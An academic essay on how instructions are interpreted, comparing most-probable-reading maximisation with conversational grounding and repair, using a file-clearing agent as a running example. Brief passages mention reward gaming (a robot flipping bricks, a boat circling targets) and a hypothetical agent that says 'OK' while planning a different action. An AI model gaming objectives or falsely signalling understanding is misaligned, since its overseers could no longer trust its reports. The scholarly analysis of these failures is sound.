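# Interpretation as joint grounding between speaker and hearer, and whether it escapes the critique of maximisation

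## Interpreting an instruction as choosing its most probable reading

Interpreting an instruction means using the words and the circumstances to work out what the speaker wants done, since the words alone are seldom enough. Pragmatics, the branch of linguistics that studies meaning in context, often treats this as recognising the speaker's intention, an idea associated with the philosopher Paul Grice. One way to make the idea precise is to say that the hearer considers several things the speaker could have meant, judges how probable each one is, and acts on the most probable.

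Some critics of artificial intelligence object to choosing the most probable reading of an instruction, because an agent that keeps only that reading loses information that a careful decision needs. One reply comes from the study of conversation. Speakers and hearers correct and confirm each other as they talk, so a good interpreter may never have to choose from a list of readings. Whether this reply works depends on exactly what the critics object to.

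### The point estimate

Suppose a software agent with access to a company's shared folder receives the instruction "Clear out the old reports before the audit". The speaker may want the agent to delete the reports, to archive them, or to move them out of the shared folder. The agent gives these readings probabilities of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20. This probability distribution over what the speaker may want is the agent's belief, which it can update as the conversation goes on.

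Bayes' rule gives the belief. Write $u$ for the utterance, $c$ for the context and $i$ for a possible intent:

$$P(i \mid u, c) = \frac{P(u \mid i, c)\,P(i \mid c)}{\sum_j P(u \mid j, c)\,P(j \mid c)}$$

The prior, $P(i \mid c)$, is how likely the intent was before anyone spoke. The likelihood, $P(u \mid i, c)$, is how likely a speaker with that intent would be to choose those words. Suppose people in this office want old files deleted 30% of the time, archived 50% and moved 20%, and would phrase the request this way with probability 0.6, 0.28 and 0.4 respectively. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.18, 0.14 and 0.08, and dividing these by their sum, 0.40, gives probabilities of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20. Archiving was the most common wish beforehand, but deletion is now the most probable reading because people who want files deleted are more likely to say "clear out".

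So far the agent has discarded nothing. The point-estimate picture adds one more step:

$$\hat{\imath} = \arg\max_i P(i \mid u, c)$$

The argmax is the option that scores highest on a given measure, here probability. Choosing it gives a point estimate, a single value used in place of the full range of possibilities. In the example, the argmax is "delete", so the agent deletes the reports.

Some linguists hold this view of interpretation outright. In *Explaining Particle Typology in Minimal Bayesian Pragmatics*, Zeevat treats interpreting an utterance as finding its most probable explanation, where a proper explanation attributes an intention to the speaker and derives the words from it. *Perspectives on Bayesian Natural Language Semantics and Pragmatics* essentially reduces pragmatics to maximising probability within Grice's framework. *Bayesian interpretation and Optimality Theory* defends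 the same kind of model but adds that the hearer's estimate does not by itself make communication succeed. The speaker also has to estimate how the hearer will most probably take the words, and check that this is what she meant.

In the example, the last step loses information. Deletion is the most probable single reading, yet the probability that the speaker wants the reports to survive in some form is 0.55. Both other readings preserve the reports, which is the point that matters most, but the argmax counts them separately. It also discards the margin, since a belief of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 would have produced the same answer, "delete". A small change in the prior can also reverse the answer. Moving five percentage points of the prior from deletion to archiving changes the belief to roughly 0.39, 0.40 and 0.21, and the point estimate changes from destroying the files to keeping them.

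Some probabilistic accounts of language do not take the extra step of choosing the most probable reading. In "rational speech act" models, speaker and listener reason about each other's choices, and the listener ends up with a probability distribution over possible meanings, as *Probabilistic modeling of rational communication with conditionals* (2021) sets out. The speaker usually chooses words by a "softmax", a rule that favours high-scoring utterances without always picking the top one. A parameter controls how strongly the rule favours them, and the rule approaches strict maximisation as the parameter goes to infinity.

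*Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) presents a model that keeps the distribution and updates it as the two parties act. A human and a robot move through a grid of locked doors to reach one of four coloured gems, and the human makes a request such as "Can you pass me the blue key?". The model first weights each gem by its prior probability times the probability of the request under a plan to reach that gem. After each step by either party, it multiplies the weight by the probability of that step under the plan. The model's inferences had a correlation of 0.96 with the guesses of 120 people who watched the same scenes, half of whom saw no instruction. Instructions made the inferences faster and less uncertain, and later actions resolved the remaining ambiguity. An agent that had stored only "delete" could not learn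 in this way if the speaker then created a folder called "Archive", because it would have no probabilities left for that evidence to change.

### The maximisation critique

The objection to maximisers is older and wider than the question of instructions. Applied to interpretation, it has three premises:

1. A system that maximises keeps only the option with the highest score.
2. Good decisions depend on what such a system drops, such as rival readings, exceptions and the narrowness of the win.
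3. Interpreting an instruction is a maximisation of this kind, over the possible intents behind the words.

It follows that an agent which interprets instructions in this way will decide badly wherever the dropped material mattered.

The first premise is close to a definition. The literature mostly disputes the second, and Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, gives an uncompromising version of it. Sarma criticises reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training method in which people rank a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the rankings as a single number, and further training pushes the first model towards outputs with high numbers. Sarma argues that putting every value on one scale makes every value tradeable. If accuracy is worth 100 points, the system will give it up whenever doing so brings 101 points of user satisfaction. Sarma also argues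 that the argmax contains no interrupt. A forbidden act is just an act with a low score, and the system moves on to the next best one without stopping. Sarma contrasts this with a pilot who suspends a procedure when the instruments contradict each other, because continuing is impermissible whatever it might score. In the case of the reports, an approaching audit might be a reason to stop altogether before destroying records, but a maximiser can only treat it as a deduction from the score for deleting.

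Wang (2025) discusses a different kind of loss in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*. Two options are incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equal. The usual test is to improve one of them slightly. Someone torn between a holiday in Lisbon, which is cheap, and one in Barcelona, which has Gaudí's buildings, will probably still be torn if Lisbon becomes a few euros cheaper. If the two had been equal, the discount would have settled the choice. A system that adds up weighted scores can only return "better", "worse" or "equal", so it can't identify the choice as hard. Listing every option that no other option beats on all counts doesn't help, because the list mixes hard choices with easy ones. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) makes the related complaint that representing values by a utility function neglects the possibility that they are incommensurable.

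Wang separates this hardness from uncertainty, a distinction that matters for instructions. An agent that does not know whether the speaker wants files deleted or archived is uncertain, and it could in principle preserve that uncertainty by keeping a belief over both intents. But a speaker may want both a tidy folder and a complete record without having decided how to trade one against the other. A belief over intents does not represent that conflict unless "undecided" is one of the intents.

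There are also more practical reasons to distrust the most probable reading. *we can do better than argmax*, a post about how people should choose causes and careers, argues that picking the highest estimate works when the resources at stake are marginal, the estimates are not changing quickly and the chooser already understands the whole range of options. Instructions can easily fail the last two conditions, because the speaker's next sentence may overturn the estimates and the list of readings may be incomplete. For example, "old" may have meant superseded drafts, whatever their date, in which case all three readings apply to the wrong files.

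The third premise is the weakest as a general claim. It fits Zeevat's account and, at least up to the last step, the calculation in *Handling Uncertainty during Plan Recognition in Task-Oriented Consultation Systems* (2013). That system scores each combination of a reading of the earlier conversation, a reading of the new statement and a relation between the two by the probability that the speaker intended it. The premise doesn't fit the model of Ying and colleagues, which never selects a reading. Sarma's argument doesn't establish the premise either, because the fact that a training process maximised a reward does not show that the trained model ranks the possible intents behind an instruction by probability and keeps the first.

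### Do language agents escape?

Some philosophers think that agents built on language models fall outside critiques of this type. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2023) define a language agent as a program that stores its beliefs, desires and plans as ordinary sentences and calls on a large language model to reason from them to action. Older systems pursued a mathematical objective, and some met it in ways their designers did not intend. One team wanted a robot to stack red Lego bricks on blue ones and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside, and the robot learned to flip the red brick over. Another team rewarded a simulated racing boat for hitting targets along the course, and the boat circled in a lagoon hitting the same targets. A language agent does not need a mathematical objective. Its designers write "Put the red Legos on top of the blue Legos", and the model's common sense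 rules out flipping them. *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (2022) similarly argued that objective functions are too rigid, whereas language can convey information to any degree of specificity.

The argument is strong against badly written reward functions but weaker when applied to interpretation, because it assumes that a goal put into words has a clear interpretation across different situations. That is plausible for the bricks but false for the reports. An interpreter using common sense would have to choose among deleting, archiving and moving the reports, and if it chooses the most probable reading, the third premise applies directly to that choice.

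Others dispute that language models escape the critique of maximisation. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) warned that systems which only produce text can also game a misspecified objective. The forum post *Language Models can be Utility-Maximising Agents* describes how to turn a language model into an explicit maximiser by training it on records of actions, states and rewards, having it predict the total future reward for every available action, and taking the action with the highest prediction. This shows only that a language model can be part of a maximiser, which Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini can accept. Sarma goes further, holding that no variant of a model trained by RLHF escapes, including models trained to refuse harmful requests or follow written principles, since the refusals and principles enter training as rewards. Wang is more hesitant, because a language model predicts text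 and does not optimise over real options. The argument about hard choices may therefore not apply to it directly, although its training did collapse several objectives into one.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini anticipated the worry that the underlying model might covertly steer the agent. Part of their answer was that the model has no reason to do so, because nobody tells it that its outputs drive an agent. That part is out of date, since Anthropic trains its Claude models using *Claude's Constitution*, which discusses Claude's work as an autonomous agent at some length. Their more basic point, that the goal itself is a readable sentence, still holds. The question remains open, and *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists it among the limits of its own argument about goal-directed systems, because if Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini are right, pursuit of a fixed proxy goal belongs to a kind of architecture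 that people can stop using.

### Readings, acts and policies

The system could be maximising over any of three things, and much of the disagreement is easier to follow once it is clear which one is meant.

The maximisation can be over readings, as in the formula for $\hat{\imath}$ above. The agent picks the most likely intent and then acts as if that intent were certain.

It can sit over acts, given a belief. The agent then keeps all three readings and picks the act that does best on average across them:

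$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_i P(i \mid u, c)\,U(a, i)$$

Here $U(a, i)$ is how well act $a$ turns out if the speaker meant $i$. The best act may not be the one that fits the most probable reading. For example, archiving a report could be the best choice even though the speaker more probably meant deletion, because they can still delete an archived report tomorrow.

Or it can sit over whole dialogue policies. A dialogue policy is the rule, written or learned, by which an agent chooses its next move (ask, act, confirm, wait) given the conversation so far. If $r_t$ is the score at turn $t$, the best policy is

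$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big]$$

and the agent may follow it without ever naming a most probable intent.

The guidance that AI companies publish for their models mixes choosing a reading with choosing an act. Anthropic asks Claude to identify the "most plausible interpretation" of what people want, neither too literal nor too liberal, which is nearly the same as choosing the most probable reading. The same passage tells Claude to ask for clarification when an instruction is genuinely ambiguous, but a ranking of readings can't determine how close in probability they must be for the instruction to count as ambiguous. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) leans towards choosing acts. One of its examples of a misunderstood task is an assistant that deletes all the files when asked to "clean up my desktop". Where goals are unclear, the assistant should keep the expected irreversible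 harm from a misunderstanding low, and estimating that harm requires considering every reading with a real chance of being right. Even when a user explicitly asks the assistant to delete old promotional emails, the recommended reply proposes archiving them.

Other passages of the document only make sense for policies. The assistant and the user should share an understanding of when the assistant must pause for approval, and the assistant should avoid needless questions, because people asked to confirm every trivial step may get into the habit of approving everything. That habit builds up over many questions rather than from any single one. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record an August 2026 update to the document, but the main changes they list concern other matters.

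None of this guidance shows that the models compute a maximum at any level. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the advice on side effects as a set of considerations to balance rather than a single mechanical rule, and adds that ambiguity does more harm as models act more on their own.

The three-premise critique is about maximising over readings. An agent that maximises over acts still uses the 0.35 and the 0.20, so the complaint about lost ambiguity is much weaker against it. The complaint about a single scale still applies, since $U$ and $r_t$ are single numbers.

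According to the grounding reply, speaker and hearer establish together what an instruction means, through feedback and through repair, the ways people deal with problems in speaking, hearing or understanding. An interpreter that takes part in this process may have no single best reading at any stage, in which case the critique of maximisation would not apply to it.

The counter-reply is that such an interpreter still has to choose when to ask, act or wait, so maximisation returns in the policy for making those choices.

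## How speakers and hearers establish common ground

The grounding reply relies mainly on work that the psychologist Herbert Clark and his colleagues published from the 1980s onwards. They studied how two people in a conversation come to agree that one of them has understood the other. They started from the idea of common ground, which came from philosophy.

### Common ground as what people presuppose

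The common ground of a conversation is what the parties take each other to know, believe and have agreed. Stalnaker's *Common Ground* (2002) explains it through presupposition. To presuppose something is to take it for granted as background information. The attitude is social, because a speaker presupposes something only if she presupposes that the others do too. Someone who says "Clear out the old reports before the audit" presupposes that there are old reports, that there will be an audit, and that the agent knows which reports and which audit she means. If the agent has not heard of the audit, it will usually accept that there is one, and that information becomes common ground. Philosophers call this accommodation.

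In the simplest version, common ground is common belief. If $E\varphi$ means that everyone in the conversation believes $\varphi$, then

$$C\varphi \iff E\varphi \wedge EE\varphi \wedge EEE\varphi \wedge \dots$$

A proposition $\varphi$ is common belief when everyone believes it, everyone believes that everyone believes it, and so on. Alice presupposes $\varphi$ when she believes it is common belief, written $B_a C\varphi$. Alice and Bob can therefore presuppose different things, but only if at least one of them has a false belief. For example, a person giving an agent an instruction about old files may think it is common ground that "old" means superseded, when the agent has only ever sorted files by date.

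Nobody can check an infinite list of beliefs. Clark (2025), in *Common Ground*, an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, calculates that stopping after four levels of belief would still require two people to verify 30 propositions, and ten people more than 11,000. Clark finds the philosopher David Lewis's version of common ground more plausible as a description of what people have in mind. In Lewis's version, common ground rests on a shared basis, such as two people agreeing aloud to meet at the British Museum at noon. Both know they made the agreement, and it shows each of them that the other knows this and that both expect to meet.

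In Stalnaker's early work, an assertion adds its content to the common ground unless somebody rejects it. Clark and his colleagues thought that this left out most of what speakers and hearers do to establish common ground.

### Presentation and acceptance

Suppose Ann tells Bob "She's leaving", and means that Connie is leaving her job. Bob may not be listening. He may hear "She's sleeping", or think that Ann means Diane, or think that Connie is leaving her husband. In any of these cases he may have no reason to object, and he and Ann will then have different ideas of what is common ground. Clark and Schaefer (1989) used this example in *Contributing to Discourse* to argue that the absence of an objection is not enough evidence of understanding. People also look for positive evidence, and they keep working until they have enough. Grounding is this joint work of making an utterance part of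 the common ground.

Clark and Schaefer's grounding criterion defines how much understanding is enough. The speaker, whom they call the contributor, and the partners must "mutually believe that the partners have understood what the contributor meant", and that understanding must meet "a criterion sufficient for current purposes".

Researchers in artificial intelligence also use "grounding" in a different sense, to mean linking words to things in the world. This is the subject of the "symbol grounding problem", a name that the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad made popular in 1990. A robot whose camera can pick out blue keys has linked the words "blue key" to the world, but it may still fetch a key when the speaker only wanted to know where it was. Conversely, two people on the telephone can ground an address in the conversational sense even if neither has ever visited it.

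Clark and Schaefer divide each contribution into two phases. In the presentation phase, the speaker, A, presents an utterance for the hearer, B, to consider, assuming that strong enough evidence from B will show that she understands it. In the acceptance phase, B gives evidence that she believes she understands, assuming that A will then also believe that she does. If B didn't notice the utterance, noticed it without hearing the words, or heard the words without understanding them, the acceptance phase begins with a repair, such as "Pardon?".

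Clark and Schaefer list five kinds of positive evidence, roughly from weakest to strongest. If the utterance is "Clear out the old reports before the audit", the hearer could give each kind as follows:

1. Continued attention: the hearer goes on listening and doesn't look puzzled.
2. A relevant next contribution: "When do the auditors arrive?"
3. Acknowledgement: "OK."
4. Demonstration: "So I'll put everything from before 2024 in the archive."
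5. Verbatim display: "Clear out the old reports before the audit."

The evidence of understanding that people expect depends on what is at stake. A caller who asks directory enquiries for a number usually repeats it back, whereas someone listening to an anecdote only needs to nod. Clark and Schaefer tested the model on the London-Lund corpus, a large collection of casual British conversations secretly recorded in and around universities. Listeners signalled acceptance frequently. In turns of 30 words or more, the listener said "yes" or "m" after a median of nine words, and the transcripts left out nods and smiles, which can also signal acceptance.

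Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, illustrate the two phases with a four-turn exchange from the same corpus, between speakers they call Alan and Barbara. Alan asks, with some stumbling, "do you and your husband have a car". Barbara pauses and says "have a car?". Alan says "Yeah", and Barbara answers "No".

Alan's first turn is the presentation. Although he has uttered a complete question, Clark and Brennan hold that he has not yet asked Barbara whether she has a car, because she has not understood him. She apparently understood the first part but heard the last phrase without understanding it, so she repeats that phrase. Her query is itself a small contribution inside the acceptance phase of the larger one. She presents it, and Alan accepts it by saying "Yeah". Her "No" then answers the original question and gives Alan evidence that she has understood it, since "No"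 is a suitable answer to a question about owning a car. If she had replied "About six years", Alan would have known that something had gone wrong.

Even the "No" settles the matter only if Alan lets it stand. Clark and Schaefer point out that people can tell only in retrospect where a question ended and its answer began, because the questioner might still reject the answer as a reply to a question he had not asked.

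### The tangram experiment

The car exchange shows the process once, whereas Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, studied how two people ground references to the same things repeatedly. Eight pairs of Stanford students took part, with an opaque screen between partners. Each partner had the same twelve cards showing tangrams, abstract figures made from the seven pieces of a Chinese puzzle. One partner, the director, had the cards in a target order, and the other, the matcher, had to rearrange a randomly ordered set to match. They could talk as much as they liked. Each pair did the task six times, with new orders each time. Across all pairs, only 2% of placements were wrong.

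The directors used an average of 41 words per figure on the first trial and 8 on the sixth. Their turns per figure fell from 3.7 to about one. One director first described a figure as a person ice skating with two arms stuck out in front. On the second trial this became "the person ice skating that has two arms?", and from the fourth trial onwards it was "the ice skater". The simplest kind of exchange, in which the director names the figure and the matcher says "okay", rose from 18% of placements to 84%. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992), in *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation*, found the same pattern in a later study, where one pair went from 54 words and six turns on a figure to four words and two turns.

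Some of this could come from the director's practice alone. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs did not run a condition in which the matcher had to keep quiet, but they could cite earlier experiments by Robert Krauss and Sidney Weinheimer, in which speakers shortened their descriptions less when talking into a tape recorder.

Within each trial, directors also used fewer words as they worked through the twelve positions, but this decline shrank from 4.6 words per position on the first trial to 0.4 on the last. If words served only to distinguish a figure from those still left, directors would have used fewer as they went, but the decline should have been as steep on the last trial as on the first. Part of the flattening was inevitable, because directors averaged only 8 words by the last trial and had little room to use fewer. Even as a share of the average, though, the decline per position roughly halved,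 from 11% to 5%. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs concluded that by the end the pairs were relying on descriptions they had already agreed.

The matchers helped to make those descriptions. One director described a figure as a person carrying something that stuck out to the left and looked like an upside-down hat. The matcher asked, "The guy that's pointing to the left again?", and the director agreed. On the next trial the director called the figure "the guy pointing to the left". Different pairs settled on different names for the same figure, such as "ice skater" and "ballerina", and each name worked for the pair that had accepted it.

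Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs explain these results by a principle of least collaborative effort: the two partners try to minimise the work they do between them, from the start of a contribution to its acceptance. Older theories held that the speaker tries to produce the shortest phrase that will identify the object. The principle explains why speakers so often say things they know to be inadequate. Someone who cannot remember a name says "what's-his-name" and lets the listener supply it, because a long silence would be more work for both of them. A director who does not know how the matcher sees a figure tries out a description with rising intonation and leaves the matcher to correct it. The principle also explains why people prefer to correct their own mistakes, since a correction by the listener usually takes extra turns.

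The grounding technique that takes the least effort depends on the medium. In speech, a listener can say "okay" at the right moment without interrupting, but on a keyboard the same word is harder to time and may disturb the other person's typing. Clark and Brennan therefore predicted that people would choose the techniques that required the least combined effort in their medium. Later figures fit this prediction. Traum reports in *Computational Models of Grounding in Collaborative Systems* that partners gave some grounding response to over 93% of substantive turns in one set of spoken problem-solving dialogues. Among people solving a mystery through typed messages and a shared whiteboard, the figure was 41%. The whiteboard probably accounts for some of the difference, because anything written there stayed in view.

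### How grounding differs from a point estimate

An agent can pick the most probable reading of "Clear out the old reports" without involving the speaker. She need not know that it has settled on deletion, and its calculation would be the same if she had left. Grounding requires both of them to believe that the agent has understood, and each to believe that the other believes so too. Neither can bring this about alone. Clark and Schaefer compare it to shaking hands, which Ann can do with Bob only if he does his part. If Bob is unconscious, Ann can move his hand up and down, but they are not shaking hands.

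Maximisation selects the most probable reading, however low its probability, whereas the grounding criterion is a threshold that changes with the purpose of the conversation. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs give the example of a man telling a woman where he lives. If she wants to get to his house, she will check every turning, but if they are just making conversation at a party, a vague idea will do. Similarly, "OK" may be enough evidence of understanding when the task is to sort the reports by date, but not when the files could be lost permanently. A probability of 0.45 could meet the criterion in one case and fall far short of it in another.

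A hearer may still form a point estimate during grounding. Clark and Schaefer distinguish between specifying the content of a contribution and grounding it, and they say little about how a hearer arrives at an interpretation. An agent could calculate that deletion is the most probable reading, drop the other two, say "I'll delete everything from before 2024, all right?", and wait for an answer. That would fit the contribution model. Unlike the silent agent, this one gives the speaker a chance to bring back a dropped reading while the files still exist. So the model gives some protection against the loss of rival readings, but it does not show that an interactive interpreter never selects a best one.

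The protection also depends on honest and informative evidence. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs admit that listeners are under pressure to accept what they hear, because a query always takes effort and may offend the speaker or make the listener look incompetent. Listeners therefore tolerate gaps in their understanding and sometimes pretend to have none. If the agent says "OK" while planning to delete the files, and the speaker then expects it to archive them, both may wrongly believe that the instruction is common ground.

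Sometimes the hearer can't respond. Clark's examples are radio, television and newspapers, where reporters have to guess what their audience already knows. Similarly, an agent that finds a written instruction from someone it can't reach has to guess what the writer meant, and the grounding reply is of little use in that case.

### Traum's objections

David Traum, a computer scientist who built dialogue systems and wanted to use the contribution model, gave the most detailed criticism of it in two papers. In *On Clark and Schaefer's Contribution Model and its applicability to Human-Computer Collaboration*, he first argues that the model leads to a regress. Clark and Schaefer treat every signal as a presentation, including signals of acceptance. If B's "uh huh" is a presentation, A must accept it, B must then accept A's acceptance, and no contribution is ever complete.

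Clark and Schaefer had seen this problem and answered that people expect the evidence to get weaker at each step. In one of their examples, A reads out a book number, "F six two". B repeats it, A says "yes", and B says "thanks very much" and moves on. A accepted the repetition with only a "yes", and B accepted the "yes" simply by continuing the conversation. Clark and Brennan add that continued attention and a relevant next turn do not require a separate presentation, so the process can stop there.

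Traum replies that evidence which keeps getting weaker must eventually reach zero, and asks how anyone could tell needing little or no evidence from needing none. He also doubts that moving on always shows understanding. A short answer such as "No" is good evidence that B understood a question, because it would make no sense if nobody had asked one. But if A keeps talking after B says "uh huh", A may have accepted the "uh huh" or not noticed it, and A's next words would be the same either way. This seems right, though it weakens the idea that every signal needs acceptance more than it weakens the grounding criterion itself. Traum notes proofs that no number of acknowledgements can guarantee perfect mutual belief when messages may get lost. People therefore have to settle for less than certainty, and the criterion allows this because it requires only what is "sufficient for current purposes".

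Traum also questions the ranking of evidence. A demonstration is usually better evidence of understanding than a verbatim display, because repeating words shows only that the hearer heard them. The instruction about the reports supports his point. An agent that repeats "clear out the old reports" has ruled out none of the three readings, whereas one that offers to put the reports in the archive has committed itself to one.

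His main complaint is that the model describes finished conversations. Suppose someone says "Move the boxcar to Corning" and then "and load it with oranges", and the partner says "ok" once, at the end. On Clark and Schaefer's analysis, the two instructions form a single presentation. If the partner also says "ok" after the first instruction, they form two. The first utterance is identical in both cases, so an agent that has just heard it cannot tell whether the presentation is complete. It can find out only from what happens next, but it has to decide what to do before then.

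Clark and Schaefer could accept most of this, since they had said that the structure of a contribution emerges as people talk and is often clear only afterwards. Traum concedes that they never intended the model as a design for machines, and mentions that Janet Cahn and Clark's co-author Susan Brennan later reformulated it in computational terms.

Traum's own solution replaces the two phases with seven "grounding acts", each of which a speaker can perform in a single utterance: initiate, continue, acknowledge, repair, request a repair, request an acknowledgement, and cancel. A table gives the state of the conversation after each act. When the agent hears "Move the boxcar to Corning", the content is waiting for acknowledgement, whatever comes later. An "ok" makes it grounded. Traum stipulates that acknowledgements do not themselves need acknowledgement, which ends the regress. He admits two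 weaknesses: content is either grounded or not, with no degrees, and a repeated phrase may be an acknowledgement, a repair or a request for repair.

He also treats "grounded" as a "best guess" that later repairs can overturn. This matters for the original question because the system keeps a single value for whether the parties understand each other, just as the point-estimate interpreter keeps a single value for what the speaker meant.

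The table shows which acts are possible in each state, but not how to choose between them. An agent that has just heard "Clear out the old reports before the audit" may acknowledge the instruction or request a repair. Traum sketched a formula for making this choice, which weighs how much an act would add to the grounding against the effort it would take.

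## How later turns settle what an utterance meant

In Traum's system, grounded content can lose that status if somebody repairs it later. Conversation analysts, who study recordings and close transcripts of ordinary talk, have found that people also make such repairs, and often settle what an utterance meant only after the other person has responded to it. If so, a hearer's first reading does not have to be right, as long as the speaker notices the mistake in time to correct it.

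### Who starts a repair and who completes it

*The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation* (Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks, 1977) uses the word "repair" rather than "correction" because much of what it describes involves no mistake. A speaker who searches for a forgotten name is repairing her talk, and so is one who breaks off "the bell" to say "the doorbell". People also leave many real errors unrepaired.

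The person who starts a repair may not be the one who completes it. If "self" is the speaker of the troublesome words and "other" is anyone else, there are four combinations:

| Who starts it | Who completes it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Self | Self | A speaker says "this year I mean this quarter". |
| Other | Self | Dan says that Al is here. Roger asks "He is?", and Dan replies "Well he was". |
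| Self | Other | A speaker cannot think of Mr Watts's first name, and the listener supplies "Dan Watts". |
| Other | Other | A speaker says that a group was "playing around", and the listener offers "fooling around" instead. |

Speakers complete most repairs themselves, even when someone else starts them. This is partly because the speaker has the first chance, during her own turn and in the short gap after it, and listeners often wait a little longer before responding. In one recording of three children playing water tag, Steven counts "six, eleven, eight, nine, ten". Susan waits until he reaches ten, then only repeats his numbers as a question. He makes the same mistake again, Nancy says "Eleven?", and Steven puts in the seven himself. Schegloff and colleagues call this pattern a preference for self-correction. By "preference" they mean a regular feature of how people organise their turns,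 whatever those people want.

Listeners can ask for a repair in weaker or stronger ways. They can say "Huh?" to signal only that something went wrong, "Who?" to ask which person the speaker meant, or "You mean X?" to propose an answer. For example, when Lori says that single beds are awfully thin to sleep on, Ellen asks whether she means narrow, and Lori agrees.

### How often listeners start a repair

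Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*, measured how often listeners ask for repairs in twelve languages from eight families on five continents. The languages included Mandarin, Siwu (spoken in Ghana) and Argentine Sign Language. For each language, researchers filmed about four hours of informal talk among family and friends. They sampled ten-minute stretches from as many different conversations as possible, so that no single group would dominate the results.

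The 48.5 hours of talk contained 2,053 cases in which a listener started a repair, or about one every 1.4 minutes. Excluding repeated attempts to fix the same problem, 95% of the requests came within 4.13 minutes of the previous one. The three forms that Ellen could have chosen from (an open "Huh?", a narrower "Who?" and a proposed answer) made up an average of 92% of cases across the languages. People tended to use the most specific form they could. When noise had interfered with the original words, the estimated probability of an open request rose from 39% to 78%, presumably because the listener had not caught enough to ask anything narrower. The request and the answer together were on average about as long as the turn they fixed.

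These figures count the problems that listeners noticed and mentioned, including problems of hearing, so they don't measure how often people misunderstand each other. They also come from face-to-face conversations. *Conversational repairs on Reddit* found that users often start repairs but frequently don't complete them, which matters for an agent that takes written instructions.

The count also misses listeners who wrongly believe they have understood. Only the listener's response can reveal such a mistake.

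### Repair after the next turn

People show how they have understood a turn by responding to it. Someone who answers "Fine" to "How are you?" shows that she took it as a finished question and not as an invitation to tell a long story. She may not mean to show this, but the first speaker can see it and object. Schegloff (1992), in *Repair after Next Turn*, studied what happens when the first speaker does object.

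One of Schegloff's examples comes from a Civil Defense headquarters, where a press officer called Annie asks the chief engineer which ones are closed and which are open. He starts pointing out shelters. "I don't mean on the shelters, I mean on the roads", says Annie. The engineer says "Oh!" and, after a pause, begins to list closed roads. Schegloff calls Annie's correction a third position repair, because it follows the original turn and the response to it. Such repairs often begin with "no", reject the mistaken reading ("I don't mean X") and then restate the point ("I mean Y"). They give the listener, who usually responds differently, another chance to respond to the original turn.

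Sometimes the listener discovers the mistake one step later. Just after New Year, a visiting researcher called Marty asks Loes, the receptionist who looks after the supplies, whether she has a calendar. She says yes and reaches for the one on her desk. Marty asks whether she has one that hangs on the wall, and Loes says "Oh, you want one." Schegloff had only a handful of examples of such fourth position repairs, since few misunderstandings last that long.

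Loes had already acted on one reading of Marty's question, that he wanted to look something up, but she could still find the other by going back over his words. So the complaint that a maximiser loses the rival readings has less force against an interpreter that keeps the original words. The agent with the old reports could do as Loes did if it had stored the instruction as well as its reading, "delete".

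Schegloff describes third and fourth position repair as the last defence of "intersubjectivity", or shared understanding, that the structure of conversation provides. After that, people can discover a misunderstanding only if the subject happens to come up again.

This defence depends on somebody noticing the problem and choosing to mention it. In one telephone call, Betty asks Ann whether her husband, Bud, did not go golfing after all. Ann thinks the question is about herself and complains that she can't go boating or golfing. Betty sympathises, then asks about Bud again as if for the first time. If she had not asked again, she would have seemed to accept Ann's reading.

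In another case, neither speaker noticed the misunderstanding at the time. During the Vietnam War, a caller to a radio programme argued with the host about whether American troops were "there" under the United Nations. The caller meant Korea, and the host thought he meant Vietnam. Each reply made sense as a disagreement, so each man thought the other was badly informed, and they were almost shouting by the end of the call. They discovered the mistake only because the caller rang back later to quote the *World Almanac*. Checking each other's replies had not helped, because a reply exposes a misreading only if it doesn't make sense as a response.

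### The three-turn model

Later researchers built a theory of meaning on these observations. Elder and Haugh (2018), in *The interactional achievement of speaker meaning*, follow a single utterance, $u_1$, through three turns:

1. A says $u_1$, which makes available a reading of how A expects B to take it.
2. B responds, which makes available a reading of how B took $u_1$.
3. A responds in turn, which makes available a reading of how A thinks B took $u_1$.

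In the third turn, A can correct B's reading, or confirm it by saying so or by carrying on. A can also adopt B's reading, even if A first meant something else. Elder and Jaszczolt, in *Towards a dynamic functional proposition for dynamic discourse meaning*, illustrate adoption with a story Herbert Clark told about himself. He ordered English Breakfast tea, the waiter asked "That was Earl Grey?", and Clark said "Right". He had changed his mind about what he wanted the waiter to take him to mean, because a misunderstanding can be too trivial or embarrassing to correct.

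The operative meaning is the reading that both parties treat as settled and act on, even if the speaker first had something else in mind. In the restaurant, the two settled on Earl Grey, though a waiter who had estimated Clark's original intention perfectly would have brought a different tea.

Elder and Haugh label each reading with a person, a time, and whether it is private ($Pv$) or public ($Pb$). A public reading is one that other people can draw from what the person said in that setting. If $t_0$ is the moment before A speaks, the three turns produce this chain:

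$$A_{Pv}(t_0) \to A_{Pb}(t_1) \to B_{Pv}(t_1) \to B_{Pb}(t_2) \to A_{Pv}(t_2) \to A_{Pb}(t_3) \to B_{Pv}(t_3)$$

All seven are readings of the same utterance, $u_1$. For example, A's private reading at $t_2$ is what A concludes, after hearing B's response, about how B took $u_1$.

### Hints and their uptake

Elder and Haugh test the model on hints, because when someone hints, it is unclear whether they have asked for anything. In their simplest example, Chad is standing in a hallway holding his 15-month-old son's hand. He greets Debbie and asks, "Are you going to be free from 1:30 to 2:30?" His question has at least three possible readings. He may be asking whether she is free, whether she is free to watch his son, or whether she will watch his son.

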